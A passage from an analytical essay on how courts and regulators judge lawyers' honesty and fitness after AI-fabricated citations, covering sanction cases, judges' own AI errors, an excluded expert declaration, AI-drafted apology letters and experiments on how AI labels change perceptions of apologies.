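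But admitting the error does not guarantee a lighter penalty. Loudon (2026) reports that a New York appeals court ordered a lawyer who admitted not checking AI research to pay $8,000, and his firm to pay $2,500. In *Gregoire v. BART* (2026), a California lawyer whose filing cited three nonexistent cases never answered the show-cause order. The judge fined her $1,000 (Zhou, 2026), the same amount the lawyer in *Kattom* paid after a full confession, so the size of a fine does not show how candid a lawyer was.

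### Repetition, excuses and hiding

*Flycatcher Corp. v. Affable Avenue LLC*, a trademark case in New York, had the opposite outcome. Judge Failla recounts that in June 2025 a co-defendant's lawyer emailed the lawyer who had written a brief, listing at least 13 cases that did not exist and 8 that did not contain the words he had quoted. He asked the co-defendant's lawyer to check a new draft, then falsely wrote that he had already notified the court. Judge Failla first heard of the errors two days later, from the co-defendant's lawyer.

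In his response to the show-cause order, he compared lawyers to the scribes of ancient Assyria and claimed that, unlike the lawyers in *Mata*, he had acknowledged his errors immediately. The words he quoted to draw this contrast come from an article about *Mata* and do not appear in the case itself. In August, while waiting for his hearing, he submitted another brief citing a nonexistent case. "I deeply regret this clerical error," he told the judge, according to Law360's *Atty Apologizes For Citation Error In IP Dispute* (2025). He attached a screenshot of search results as proof that the case existed, but the case in it had a different citation, and the one he should have cited was at the top of the list.

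At the hearing he testified under oath that he had used several AI programs to check the brief, and that one of them might have introduced the errors. Failla found this incoherent and concluded that AI had generated the citations. She added that even if his account was true, he had broken Rule 11 by citing cases he had not read. In February 2026 she entered a default judgment against his client, so the client lost without a ruling on its defense. Before ending a case this way, judges in that court weigh five factors: bad faith, harm to others, whether there was a pattern of misconduct, whether and when the lawyer corrected it, and the risk that it will happen again. The last three depend heavily on what a lawyer does after the error is found.

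Repeating the error is poor evidence that the lawyer meant to deceive, however, because Judge Failla was already scrutinizing his citations. She wrote that he "has not, and apparently cannot, learn from his mistakes," which suggests incapacity as much as dishonesty. Her finding of bad faith is better supported, because he kept filing unchecked work after explicit warnings and so must have known that more of it was probably false. His false claim to have notified the court and his shifting testimony are better evidence about his truthfulness.

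Repetition also mattered in a New York foreclosure appeal. In *Deutsche Bank National Trust Company v. LeTennier*, Fisher (2026) counted at least 23 fabricated cases in five filings, more than half of them submitted after the opponent had raised the problem. The lawyer first called them formatting errors that he would correct in his next brief. In that brief, he conceded that citing fictitious cases was "a serious error" but corrected nothing, and he cited more of them in two later letters. When he said at oral argument that the fakes were not important to the issues, the court replied, "They are important to us," according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*.

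He also estimated that 90% of his citations were accurate, which Fisher called unacceptable "by any measure of candor." If he knew when he signed that about one citation in ten was false, he misled the court, but if he worked it out afterwards, he was frankly describing careless work. The judges ordered him to pay $5,000 for the fabrications and $2,500 for pursuing a frivolous appeal, and his client to pay another $2,500.

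In *Couvrette v. Wisnovsky*, an Oregon family's dispute over a winery, the lawyers gave no explanation for 15 fake cases and 8 fabricated quotations in three briefs. They offered only to file a list of corrections if the other side sought sanctions. The judge noted the lead lawyer's "total lack of remorse," but he set the $15,500 fine with a formula based on the false citations and quotations, NWSidebar reports, and dismissed the claims because the evidence suggested that one of the clients had taken part. An order in March 2026 added $94,704.38 in the defendants' legal fees, according to Vaquill AI's *Oregon AI Sanction* (2026), which described the case as still ongoing in October.

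A federal judge in Los Angeles based a finding of bad faith more directly on concealment. *Attempts To Hide AI Use Show Bad Faith* (Mealey's, 2026) reports that a lawyer tried to hide that AI had caused errors in his briefing and did not disclose that this had happened three times. The judge fined him $2,500 and ordered him to file a declaration in every case in which he appears. The judge did not have to infer bad faith from carelessness, as the judge in *Johnson v. Dunn* did, because a lawyer who hides the source of an error knows there is something to hide.

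### Feldman's review of 100 cases

Published cases are a poor guide to how often candor helps, because commentators prefer dramatic ones. For a broader view, Feldman (2026), in *After the Hallucination*, reviewed 100 of the most recent resolved US matters from Charlotin's database that involved lawyers. He then drew a stricter sample of cases with a meaningful connection to AI, a final outcome and enough information to assess how the lawyer responded.

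Nearly every case with a highly significant error ended in a serious consequence for the lawyer. Serious consequences were much more common when lawyers gave misleading explanations, blamed others, repeated the misconduct or added new errors after being alerted. They were much less common when lawyers promptly admitted the error. The free part of the article gives no percentages and does not state the size of the stricter sample, so readers without a subscription can't tell how large the differences are or whether a handful of cases produced them.

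The pattern fits what judges say they do, but it does not show how much the lawyers' responses changed the outcomes, because the number of errors also varied. The firm in *Green Building* had two fake citations to explain, while *Fletcher* involved 21 errors and *LeTennier* at least 23 fabricated cases. A few errors are easier to admit than many, and a lawyer with a worse brief faces more questions and so has more chances to give a bad answer. Separating the effect of the response from that of the errors would require comparing lawyers who made similar errors but responded differently.

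The evidence about each response also comes largely from the court's own account. A judge who has decided on a heavy penalty has reason to describe the lawyer's explanation in unflattering terms, which would make the link between poor explanations and heavy penalties look stronger than it is. The database may also understate the benefit of admitting an error. A lawyer who finds a fake citation, withdraws the brief and tells everyone may never become the subject of a decision, so the database probably misses many of the most successful admissions. Even a perfect study of penalties would measure how courts reward admissions, not whether the people who made them were honest.

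### Demeanor and remorse

Failla remarked that the lawyer in *Flycatcher* "struggled to make eye contact." Psychologists have repeatedly found that people do little better than chance when they judge truthfulness from demeanor, and a frightened honest person may well look away. But the remark mattered little to her decision, because the false claim about notifying the court, the misattributed quotation and the screenshot were damaging regardless of his eye contact.

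Tone mattered more in *Doc App v. Leafwell*, a Florida case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *As Colossal a Collection of Excuses and Projection* reproduces the ruling, in which the judge found that the lawyer's "defiant tone" undermined his claim to take responsibility for his mistakes. Defiance is ambiguous, because people who believe an accusation is false often sound defiant. But the judge also checked the lawyer's explanation for one fake citation. He blamed a clerical error and said he had meant to cite a real case that supported an injunction. She read that case and found that the word "injunction" did not appear in it.

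The lawyer later asked her to reconsider. He accepted that he deserved some sanction but objected that she had relied on the tone of his emails and his suspected use of AI, neither of which her show-cause order had mentioned. His objection has force, because a lawyer cannot answer an inference without knowing that the judge is drawing it, and *Flycatcher* repeats the general rule that a court must give notice and a chance to respond before it sanctions a lawyer. The two judges in *Fletcher* and *LNU* who wrote about lesser sanctions were in a stronger position, because their courts had put their doubts to the lawyers first. The Florida lawyer's second filing was also far more contrite than his first. He had been sanctioned in between, but the facts of the case had not changed, so the new tone is weak evidence of his honesty.

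### Lawyers who do not know that AI was involved

A lawyer can deny using AI and be sincerely wrong, because research services now include AI features and colleagues do not always say what they used. In *Lacey v. State Farm*, a junior lawyer thanked the special master for catching two errors "inadvertently included" and did not mention AI. The lawyer who had used it had not told his colleagues, according to ABA Journal. *Calif. Atty Apologizes, Blames OpenCase For False Citations* (Perez, 2026) describes another California case, in which a lawyer said that false citations had appeared in his draft only after he ran a citation check with a product called OpenCase.

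Courts expect lawyers who do not know how an error happened to find out, or to say that they do not know. In *LNU*, one of the lawyers revealed at oral argument that a brief writer who was not yet licensed had worked on the brief and that no licensed lawyer had read the cases. The lawyers may not have known at first that AI was responsible, but they had no basis for blaming typing errors. The judges found that they had made false statements "knowingly or recklessly," which applies whether or not they knew the cause. Failla similarly noted that claiming knowledge one does not have can amount to bad faith.

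This is a sound answer to a confident false explanation, but it does not justify treating every mistaken denial as a lie. A lawyer who writes "I did not use AI, and I have asked my staff, who say they did not either" has told the judge what the denial is based on, so if the denial turns out to be wrong, that is weak evidence of dishonesty.

### Reasons for silence

Lawyers who admit AI errors risk discipline, lost clients and embarrassing publicity. *Atty Fights Uphill To Nix Sanctions For Motion With AI Errors* (Atkins, 2025) describes a California lawyer who fought an order to report himself to the state bar. He argued that such mistakes were becoming common and that disciplinary proceedings could harm small practices and pro bono work. Honest lawyers have these fears too, so silence about an error is weaker evidence of dishonesty than a false statement.

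Lawyers may also hold back because of privilege, which protects confidential communications between lawyer and client. A full explanation may expose the client. In *Couvrette*, one of the clients may have generated the fake citations. In *LeTennier*, data embedded in many of the filings indicated that they came from a program in the client's name, though the lawyer said the papers were his own. A lawyer in that position might keep quiet out of loyalty. But privilege does not normally cover whether a lawyer read the cited cases before signing, which was the main thing the judges in *Fletcher* wanted to know. The lawyers in *Whiting*, who refused to answer similar questions, could have answered that one without betraying a client.

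Judges also respond to the point about fear by promising that candor will help lawyers. The Ninth Circuit wrote in *LNU* that there is "no upside to denying the use of generative AI," according to Steptoe's *The Weekly Inference*. Lawyers have reason to doubt this. The New York lawyer who admitted not checking owed more than the lawyer in *LeTennier*, and the supervising lawyer in *Wadsworth*, who contacted his opponents at once, was still facing consequences in Massachusetts more than a year later. If admitting an error helps less, more lawyers who are honest will stay silent, on advice or out of fear, and silence will be weaker evidence of dishonesty.

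### Rewarding skill at apologizing

Leniency for remorse favors people who are good at expressing it. The supervising lawyer in *Wadsworth* quoted Judge Learned Hand on the common law in his sworn declaration and called the risk that a court might rely on invented cases "a nauseatingly frightening thought." The *Flycatcher* lawyer, who invoked Assyrian scribes, was just as eloquent. But the *Wadsworth* lawyer had withdrawn the motions and paid his opponents' costs, while the *Flycatcher* lawyer put a false quotation in the apology itself.

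Promises to improve are equally easy to make. In *Yi Sheng Fang et al. v. Hechalou US LLC*, a firm pleaded that it had filed corrections, had never been sanctioned before and had adopted new policies, and that two of its lawyers had agreed to take courses on using AI in legal writing. Lawyers in *Kattom* and *Doc App* offered much the same. When nearly everyone promises training and a new policy, the promise does little to show who is sincere. The lawyer in *Fletcher* had sworn to similar improvements before filing her brief.

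Judges can avoid much of this problem by giving credit for actions that are easy to check and go against the lawyer's immediate interest. Under the Ninth Circuit's standard in *LNU*, which is a good one, a lawyer who learns of an error should immediately tell the court and the other side, and disclose where it came from. A lawyer who does this before anyone asks gives up a real chance of escaping notice, unlike one who apologizes at a hearing. Early disclosure also saves opponents and judges the work of hunting for the remaining errors. That is reason enough for a lighter penalty, and the judge does not have to decide whether the lawyer is sorry.

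## From one incident to a judgment of fitness or credibility

A judge ruling on a bad brief has to decide what the lawyer did, while a licensing body has to decide whether the lawyer should go on practicing, which means predicting the lawyer's future work. Later judges, clients and opponents make the same kind of prediction, often from one incident.

In the earlier example with invented numbers, one unchecked brief raised the chance that a lawyer habitually skips checking to 55%, and a second raised it to 93%. A second unchecked brief is stronger evidence if it comes after a warning. For example, a warning could cut the rate of skipping from 5% to 1% among ordinary lawyers but only from 55% to 30% among habitual skippers. The second brief would then raise the chance to about 97%, and the risk of mislabeling an ordinary lawyer would be less than half what it was without the warning.

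The lawyer's other work can provide evidence in their favor as well as against them. Suppose, as before, that a fabricated citation appears in 20% of unchecked briefs and 0.1% of checked ones. If someone looks up the citations in ten of the lawyer's other briefs and finds no fakes, the chance falls from 55% to about 30%. Thirty briefs without fakes would lower it to about 5%.

In *In re Jackson Hospital*, a 2025 Alabama bankruptcy case that Ropes & Gray summarizes, a law firm reviewed a lawyer's other matters after a show-cause order. It found an AI fabrication in another filing, which is evidence of a habit. The lawyer eventually admitted having "misled the Court" by denying that AI was involved, and that false denial is evidence about the lawyer's honesty.

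### Licensing decisions in Colorado, Florida and England

Colorado's presiding disciplinary judge kept the inferences separate in *People v. Crabill* (2023), where the lawyer's suspension was based on violations of four rules. The published summary doesn't link the facts to particular rules, but the likely links are fairly clear.

| Rule | Conduct that best fits it |
|---|---|
| Competence | Relied on ChatGPT for the case law in a kind of motion he had never drafted |
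| Diligence | Did not read the cases or check that they existed |
| No knowingly false statement to a court | Blamed an intern when the judge raised concerns |
| No dishonesty or deceit | Told the same lie, and said nothing at the hearing although he already knew the cases were bad |

If the lawyer had withdrawn the motion as soon as he found the problem, only the first two rows would remain. The Volokh Conspiracy's *90-Day Suspension of Colorado Lawyer* (2023) also identified the cover-up as the main problem. Six days after the hearing, he admitted in an affidavit that he had used ChatGPT. He had to serve only 90 days of the suspension if he completed two years of probation, which is a sensible way to find out whether a lapse will recur.

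A lawyer can breach a dishonesty rule without having lied. According to Vaquill AI's *AI Hallucination Sanctions* (2026), the American Bar Association's Opinion 512 warns that even an unintentional misstatement to a court can count as a misrepresentation under the model version of that rule. Anyone judging a lawyer by a disciplinary record therefore needs to know what the lawyer did as well as which rule was broken.

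In *Florida Bar v. Neusom*, the Florida Supreme Court suspended a lawyer for two years on a record that included fabricated citations. Artigliere (2026), in *AI Hallucinations, Sanctions, and Context*, argues that the lawyer's other conduct had already established his unfitness and that the fake citations only corroborated it. The lawyer had misrepresented authority, repeated arguments that a judge had rejected, and failed to appear at his own disciplinary hearing. In 2018 he had also filed a bankruptcy petition for a company's owner, told the landlord's side that it covered the company itself, and later admitted that he had filed it to stall an eviction.

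The rest of that record would support a finding of unfitness even without the AI errors. The errors alone would support a finding of carelessness. His response to the errors adds more, because when a federal court's grievance committee asked about the fabricated citations, his written answer did not address them.

The court's brief order does not describe the misconduct, so the case is easy to misread. Artigliere fears that people will remember it as a suspension for AI errors, and the coverage gives him some reason to. The Miami Herald's *Rape, shooting a brother and bungling AI among reasons Miami metro attorneys disciplined* (2025) mentioned "using AI ineptly" in its first sentence, although it later described the bankruptcy petition and the ignored court order.

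The Solicitors Disciplinary Tribunal, which hears serious charges against solicitors in England and Wales, went further in *Solicitors Regulation Authority v Kumar* (2026). The lawyer, who was on the register of foreign lawyers, represented himself in disciplinary proceedings over a 2024 conviction for knowingly employing someone whose immigration status barred him from working. His written defense, drafted with AI, cited nonexistent cases and contained misleading quotations, according to City AM's *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI evidence* (2026). He apologized after the regulator spotted them.

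The regulator added the AI use to the charges, and the tribunal removed him from the register, saying that either charge alone would have been enough (Legal Futures, *Lawyer struck off for using fake AI-generated cases before SDT*). That is a severe view of fake citations followed by an apology, but the tribunal cited a repeated failure to verify, according to Dino (2026), *UK tribunal bans foreign lawyer over AI-generated false case citations*. One could also argue that a person who won't check a document his own career depends on is unlikely to check a client's. But people defending themselves are often frightened and short of help, so they may do worse for themselves than for a client.

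The statement about the AI charge also did not affect the outcome, which the conviction had already settled. This was the tribunal's first case on AI hallucinations, and a later panel facing a lawyer with no conviction should decide the question afresh.

More cases are likely to reach that point. The regulator received 42 reports of potential AI misuse in the year to July 2026, according to ComplexDiscovery's *A lawyer fed AI citations to his own regulator* (2026). Two became public when an Upper Tribunal judge referred two immigration solicitors to it over false citations. The Law Society Gazette reported that the judge did not accept the excuse that junior staff had done the work. One of the solicitors had reported himself and admitted putting emails into ChatGPT to "improve" them, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Solicitors under probe after false citations* (2026). A referral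 is a request for the regulator to look further, so an employer or client should not treat it as a finding of unfitness.

### Invented witnesses in New Mexico

In September 2026, New Mexico's highest court held a defense lawyer in contempt over an appeal for a man serving a life sentence for murder. The lawyer's brief contained "false testimony from wholly fabricated witnesses," according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* (2026). He had given ChatGPT a computer-generated transcript and other case materials, expecting "a bulletproof summary." The justices fined him $5,000 and referred him to the disciplinary board.

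Invented testimony reflects worse on a lawyer's diligence than an invented case. An appeal depends on what happened at trial, and a lawyer who had read the transcript would have known who testified. The error therefore suggests that the lawyer skipped the central part of the job, while a fake case might show only that he skipped a final check. Invented testimony is still poor evidence of deceit, because the prosecution knew who its witnesses were and a deliberate lie would almost certainly have failed.

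The justices also found that he had shown no remorse and no concern for his client, but he told Reuters that he was remorseful and had made an honest mistake. Remorse is hard to judge, as the rulings on tone and apologies showed. The disciplinary board can learn more by finding out whether he read the transcripts in his other appeals.

Courts have punished repeated errors more heavily. Georgia's Supreme Court suspended a prosecutor from practicing before it for six months after she repeatedly filed wrong or fictitious AI-generated citations in a murder case, according to ABA Journal's *Prosecutor suspended by state supreme court for artificial intelligence use* (2026).

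### From a cover-up to character in *Miller*

In *Miller v. Regions Bank*, the Alabama judge explicitly drew a conclusion about a lawyer's character from his conduct. The lawyer had deleted his ChatGPT account after the judge ordered him to produce its history. He had told the judge that he used the free version, but his emails showed that he had bought a subscription four days before filing the brief. When he canceled the subscription, he also took a $5.27 refund, which ended his access immediately. Without the refund, he could have opened the account until the day after the judge's deadline.

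The judge wrote that lawyers who cover up AI errors "demonstrate a weakness of character unsuited to the legal profession." He also gave a narrower reason for the six-month suspension, that a court must not let someone practice before it if it can't trust that person to preserve evidence. The narrower reason is stronger because it concerns behavior the judge had just seen, in the setting where it would matter again. A weakness of character would not disappear after six months, and the order doesn't require the lawyer to show that he has changed. The length of the suspension makes more sense as deterrence, which the judge also relied on. He reasoned that lawyers would have no incentive to be candid if lying brought no greater penalty than the original error.

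Two months earlier, in *State National v. Dimon Treadwell USA*, the same judge had dealt with a lawyer who admitted using AI. The lawyer filed his explanation 26 minutes late, under a misspelled title, and arrived about ten minutes late for his hearing. The judge was concerned about a "cavalier approach," and these details are evidence of carelessness beyond the two invented quotations. Yet the judge only reprimanded him, with no fine, suspension or referral to the bar, because he had been apologetic and forthcoming.

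So this judge treats dishonesty as a much better reason than carelessness to doubt a lawyer's fitness. That is reasonable, because opponents and supervisors can catch a careless lawyer's errors if the lawyer is honest about how the work was done, but they can't rely on the answers of a lawyer who lies.

The judge in *Heimkes v. Fairhope Motorcoach Resort*, who recommended a finding of incompetence, had evidence of a wider pattern. Besides the poorly run trial, correspondence indicated that the lawyer had filed motions over his co-counsel's objections or added their signatures without consent, according to The Volokh Conspiracy. The lawyer blamed an illness, and the judge concluded that he was either lying about his health or no longer able to practice trial law. That inference is weak because a person can also have a real illness that comes and goes, or exaggerate one. Medical evidence would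 distinguish these possibilities, and the licensing body is better placed to ask for it.

### Reprimands that follow the lawyer

The *Heimkes* judge ordered the lawyer to file the opinion in every unfinished case in which he had appeared, in any court, and in every case he joined over the next 12 months. Several Alabama federal judges have issued similar orders. The terms below come from the orders and from summaries by Ropes & Gray.

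| Case | Conduct | Who must receive the order |
|---|---|---|
| *Johnson v. Dunn*, July 2025 | Five fake citations, with recklessness that the judge equated with bad faith | Clients, opponents and judges in all pending cases, and every lawyer at the firm |
| *United States v. McGee*, October 2025 | Fake cases from a research service that the lawyer thought reliable | Courts in all active cases and in any new case for 12 months |
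| *State National*, March 2026 | Two fake quotations, promptly admitted | Opponents and judges in all pending cases, and the clients in this one |
| *Heimkes*, March 2026 | Fake citations never fully corrected, and a pattern of poor work | Courts in all unfinished cases and in any new case for 12 months |
| *Miller*, May 2026 | False quotations, false denials and destroyed evidence | Clients, opponents and judges in all pending cases |

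The scope of these orders doesn't match how bad the conduct was. The lawyer in *McGee* must notify new courts for a year, although he believed his research tool was reliable, while the lawyer in *Miller*, who destroyed evidence, must notify only the courts in his pending cases. The same judge decided *McGee* and *Heimkes*, so the difference seems to reflect the judge's practice more than the lawyer's behavior.

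The case for notification is that it lets other clients, lawyers and courts, who might otherwise never find out, decide whether they need to protect themselves. UIC Law Library describes one pair of lawyers who made AI-related errors in three district courts. Bloomberg Government's *Spread of AI Hallucinations Drives Need for Sanctions Reporting* (2026), by the law professor Oliver Roberts, points out that the judiciary has no central system for tracking sanctions for such errors. He proposes that the federal courts publish totals, as they already do for some bankruptcy sanctions. Totals would reveal trends but would not help a judge assess a particular lawyer.

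Recipients may conclude more from the order than it supports. The 12,000-word *Heimkes* opinion contains the context, but a busy client may see only the word "reprimand," and an opponent has good reason to stress it. The *McGee* defendant heard the facts at the hearing, said he no longer had confidence in his lawyer, and asked for a new one despite the delay.

A finding can also follow a lawyer without any such order, as the finding in *Wadsworth v. Walmart* followed the supervising lawyer from Wyoming to Massachusetts. He signed work he hadn't read, which is a good reason to ask what he has changed since. It is a much weaker reason to conclude that he will do it again, especially since he admitted the error and paid the other side's costs.

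The Ninth Circuit took a better approach in *LNU v. Blanche*. According to Vaquill AI, the two lawyers sanctioned in the case must include a sworn statement about AI use and citation checking in everything they file with the court for two years. Each statement makes a lapse easier to detect and harder to excuse, so the court collects new evidence about the lawyers instead of circulating old evidence.

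### An expert's whole testimony in *Kohls v. Ellison*

Artigliere notes that AI errors have also appeared in expert reports. Credibility matters more for experts than for lawyers, because a judge can read the cases in a brief but usually can't redo an expert's research.

*Kohls v. Ellison* (2025) was a challenge to a Minnesota law on election deepfakes, which are realistic AI-made imitations of real people. The state relied on a sworn declaration by a Stanford professor who studies AI and misinformation. The declaration cited two academic articles that do not exist and gave the wrong authors for a third. The professor explained that he had drafted it with GPT-4o, which had apparently supplied citations where he had left himself a note to add them. He stood by his opinions, and the state asked to file a corrected declaration.

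The federal judge found the explanation plausible but refused to allow a correction and excluded the whole declaration. She wrote that citing fake sources "shatters his credibility with this Court." She stressed that he had signed under penalty of perjury and had skipped the citation check he normally did for his academic articles.

There is a good argument for judging the rest of a declaration by its references. References are the part an outsider can check, so they serve as a sample of the care that went into everything else. If an expert got three of them wrong, a judge should be less confident in the statements that nobody can check.

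The source of the errors weakens that argument, because a program that fills in missing references can produce false ones without changing the opinions, which the professor said were his own. The judge could have tested this by asking for real studies to support each opinion. The maxim "false in one thing, false in everything" doesn't support the argument either, because it traditionally concerns witnesses who lie deliberately, and she did not find that the professor had lied.

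The exclusion is easier to defend as a way of enforcing the oath. A court can refuse a sworn document that its signer did not check, without deciding whether the opinions in it are right. On that view, the ruling is good evidence that the professor was careless with one declaration, but little evidence of his expertise or honesty in general. A lawyer who cites the ruling against him in a later case should also have to show errors in his testimony there.

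### When judges make the same mistake

In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew or replaced rulings after lawyers pointed out errors. A New Jersey judge's opinion in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix contained quotations that did not appear in the cited decisions. A Mississippi judge's order blocking a state law on diversity programs named parties who were not in the case and misquoted the law.

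Both judges explained what had happened in letters that Senator Charles Grassley published in October 2025. In New Jersey, an intern had used ChatGPT, against the judge's policy. In Mississippi, a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to help with a draft. Both judges wrote that the rulings had gone out before the usual review.

False quotations suggest carelessness in a judge for the same reason they do in a lawyer. Each judge issued a ruling under his own name, and comparing it with its sources would have revealed the errors. Courts have refused to excuse lawyers who blamed their staff, as in *Farris*. The Mississippi judge also first called the errors clerical and declined to explain further. In *LNU*, the Ninth Circuit counted a similar explanation against the lawyers, though the judge, like them, may not have known the cause at first.

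The consequences were very different. Rule 11 covers people who file papers with a court, not the judges who rule on them. Parties can ask a judge to correct a ruling, or they can appeal it. Complaints of misconduct go to senior judges in the same circuit. Neither judge publicly confirmed the AI use until a senator asked. These procedural differences explain why nobody issued a show-cause order, but they do not make the same error weaker evidence of carelessness.

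Neither episode establishes that the judge is unfit, for the same reasons that one fake citation does not establish that a lawyer is. Judges are easier to assess, however, because their past rulings are public, and anyone who suspects a habit can check the citations in them.

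## Apologies, witness statements and complaints written with AI

Apologies and witness statements matter mainly as evidence about their author. A judge reads a defendant's apology to find out whether the defendant is sorry, and a tribunal reads a witness statement to find out what the witness remembers. If a chatbot wrote "I think every day about the harm I caused," the defendant may sign it truthfully, but the judge cannot tell whether the defendant had that thought before reading it. Who wrote a legal brief matters little once someone has checked it against the cases it cites.

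At the sentencing in *State v. Horcasitas*, the family of a man killed in a traffic dispute played an AI-generated video in which he appeared to forgive his killer, in words his sister had imagined. The judge called the presentation genuine, took the forgiveness as coming from the victim's heart, and imposed 10.5 years for manslaughter (Brown, 2026, *AI gave manslaughter victim a voice but made his killer's sentencing unfair*). In September 2026, an Arizona appeals court upheld the conviction but threw out the sentence because the video attributed the sister's words to the victim, a problem that telling the judge the video was artificial did not fix.

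In *Her AI-Generated Video Swayed the Judge*, Gault (2026) reports the sister's answer that her brother's "sentiment does not change." She may be right, and the ruling does not depend on her being dishonest. But her belief about what he would have said is weaker evidence of his feelings than a statement from him, and the video hid that difference.

### The Christchurch letters

In February 2026, Judge Tom Gilbert of the district court in Christchurch, New Zealand, sentenced a woman who had burned down the house she was renting and later bitten a police officer. She had submitted two letters of apology, one to him and one to the victims. Out of curiosity, he gave two chatbots the prompt "draft me a letter for a judge expressing remorse for my offending." He said the results made it immediately apparent that AI had generated both of her letters, "albeit with tweaks around the edges." The quotations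 are from a hearing transcript, as reported in ABA Journal's *Judge skeptical over remorse of defendant who used AI*.

The comparison with a chatbot's writing was a good reason to ask the woman whether she had used AI, but it would have been weak proof by itself. Apologies to judges tend to follow a formula, so a dull letter that someone wrote alone can also resemble a chatbot's. After her lawyer went over to the dock, she admitted that she had used AI to "help," according to the Otago Daily Times article *Christchurch arsonist caught using AI to write apology letters*. Her admission left open how much AI had contributed. "Help" suggests that she had something to say and needed assistance saying it, while "tweaks around the edges" suggests that the program supplied nearly everything.

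The judge started from 45 months in prison. He took off 15% for her guilty pleas, 20% for her background and mental health and 5% for remorse, which left 27 months. Her lawyer had asked for home detention and a 10% discount for remorse. New Zealand judges can consider home detention only when the sentence is two years or less, and the extra 5%, a little over two months, would not have brought hers down that far.

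The judge said that a computer-generated letter "does not really take me anywhere" in deciding whether remorse is genuine. He did not find that the woman lacked remorse, and he said he did not think poorly of her for using AI, which he called "a good tool." The prosecutor also accepted that using AI did not mean she wasn't sorry.

If the judge gave the letters no weight, the 5% must have come from something else, most likely her offer to pay reparation, though she had saved nothing toward it, and her lawyer's statement that she had stopped taking drugs. But the judge also said that using AI to draft an apology "undermines the sentiments," which sounds as if he counted the letters against her. Landymore's *Woman Uses AI to Apologize for Burning Down House, Biting Cop* reports that he thought even 5% might be "reasonably generous." He may have ignored the letters and found little other evidence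 of remorse, or he may have held them against her. The sentence is consistent with both.

### What an AI label does to a message

Khadpe, Wenzel and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication*, tested which of these two reactions people usually have in two experiments with 399 participants in the United States. Each participant imagined organizing a neighborhood fair with a friend called John, with one of them in charge and the other helping. Attendees at a community meeting then criticized or praised the plan, and John sent a message about it. Some participants saw the message labeled "parts of this message were written with the help of AI." GPT-4 had written all the messages, and the wording was the same with or without the label, so only participants' beliefs about how the messages were written differed.

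In the first experiment, 119 people read either an apology from John or a message blaming them. They rated, from 1 to 9, how likely a warm person would be to communicate as John did, and then how likely a cold person would be to do so. Psychologists use "warmth" for traits such as kindness and trustworthiness, and treat it as the standard measure of how people judge moral character. From the two ratings the researchers calculated what they call signal validity:

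signal validity for warmth = warm rating / (warm rating + cold rating)

A score of 0.5 means the message does not help to tell warm people from cold ones. Scores nearer 1 suggest warmth, and those nearer 0 suggest coldness. If the ratings were true probabilities, the score would be equivalent to a likelihood ratio, with 0.75 corresponding to a ratio of 3 and 0.5 to a ratio of 1.

The unlabeled apology scored 0.75 on average and the labeled one 0.50, so the label removed the apology's value as evidence. The label raised the blaming message's score from 0.39 to 0.50, so that message no longer suggested that John was cold. This increase was not statistically significant by itself, but the label's effect did differ significantly between the two types of message.

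The preregistered second experiment had 280 participants and added messages in which John thanked the participant or bragged. This time participants rated John's warmth directly, from 1 to 7.

| John's message | Warmth without the label | Warmth with the label |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | 5.83 | 4.75 |
| Thanks | 5.59 | 4.76 |
| Blame | 4.08 | 4.22 |
| Brag | 4.08 | 4.31 |

The drops for apologies and thanks were significant, while the small rises for blame and bragging were not. If people simply disliked AI users, John should have seemed less warm whatever he wrote. Khadpe and colleagues conclude that an AI label makes a message weaker evidence of good or bad character, but is not itself evidence of bad character. Their explanation is that people treat the effort of putting a feeling into words as a sign that the feeling is strong. When a program may have written the message, the reader can't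 tell a person who is sorry from one who only knows that an apology is due.

The participants' explanations fit this. When the researchers asked why John had used AI, participants most often said that he needed help finding the words. This accounted for 73 of the 145 reasons the researchers coded, while only 9 concerned bad character. However, the label led people to rate John as less competent, whichever message he had sent.

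With 33 to 36 people for each version of a message, the study could have missed a modest effect on blame or bragging, but it would have detected a drop as large as the one for apologies. The evidence against a blanket penalty is therefore good, but the evidence that AI makes unkind messages look kinder is weaker. The study also had no version in which John sent nothing, so it doesn't show whether an AI-assisted apology is better than none.

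A score of 0.5 means the letters don't help a judge assess remorse, which matches the Christchurch judge's statement that they took him nowhere. On that reasoning, a judge should set the letters aside and decide remorse on the remaining evidence. Reducing the discount because of the letters would treat them as evidence of indifference, which the experiments do not support.

A defendant's letter is also weaker evidence of remorse to begin with than John's was, because a defendant who isn't sorry may still write one in the hope of a shorter sentence, whereas John gained little by apologizing. Judges can be skeptical of such letters whoever wrote them. According to The Asia Business Daily's *Sex Offenders Show No Effect from Submission of Apology Letters*, South Korean prosecutors reviewed 91 verdicts in major sexual crime cases and found none in which the court had accepted remorse because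 the defendant kept sending apology letters or submitted proof of donations. The prosecutors had an interest in publicizing that result, but the sentencing guidelines they cited are based on better evidence. The article explains that courts consider whether the defendant admitted the crime, tried to repair the damage and took steps to avoid repeating it.

### Refining a message and generating one

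People's judgments also depend on how much of the message the AI wrote. In *The AI penalty and disclosure paradox* (2026), Sahebi, Formosa and Bankins showed 547 people a message in favor of remote work, either as a work email or as a social media post. Then they told each participant that the sender, "JT," had written it alone, had used AI to refine and present his thoughts, or had left it entirely to AI. Participants rated JT's trustworthiness from 1 to 7.

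| Who wrote it | Work email | Social media post |
|---|---|---|
| JT alone | 5.53 | 5.59 |
| JT with AI assistance | 5.38 | 4.80 |
| AI alone | 4.11 | 4.15 |

For the email, writing alone and writing with assistance did not differ significantly. Leaving it all to AI lowered JT's rating by more than a point in either setting. The wording of the assisted condition probably matters, because participants were told that the thoughts were JT's own, whereas a judge reading an AI-drafted letter does not know whether the thoughts are the writer's.

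Participants rated the importance of disclosing AI use at 5.40 out of 7. They also said that a disclosure would not make them think worse of a text, yet on average they trusted JT less when AI was involved. Sahebi and colleagues call wanting disclosure while penalizing it a "disclosure paradox." The experiment tests only part of that idea, because the researchers revealed the AI use and JT had no chance to disclose it.

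### Character references and witness statements

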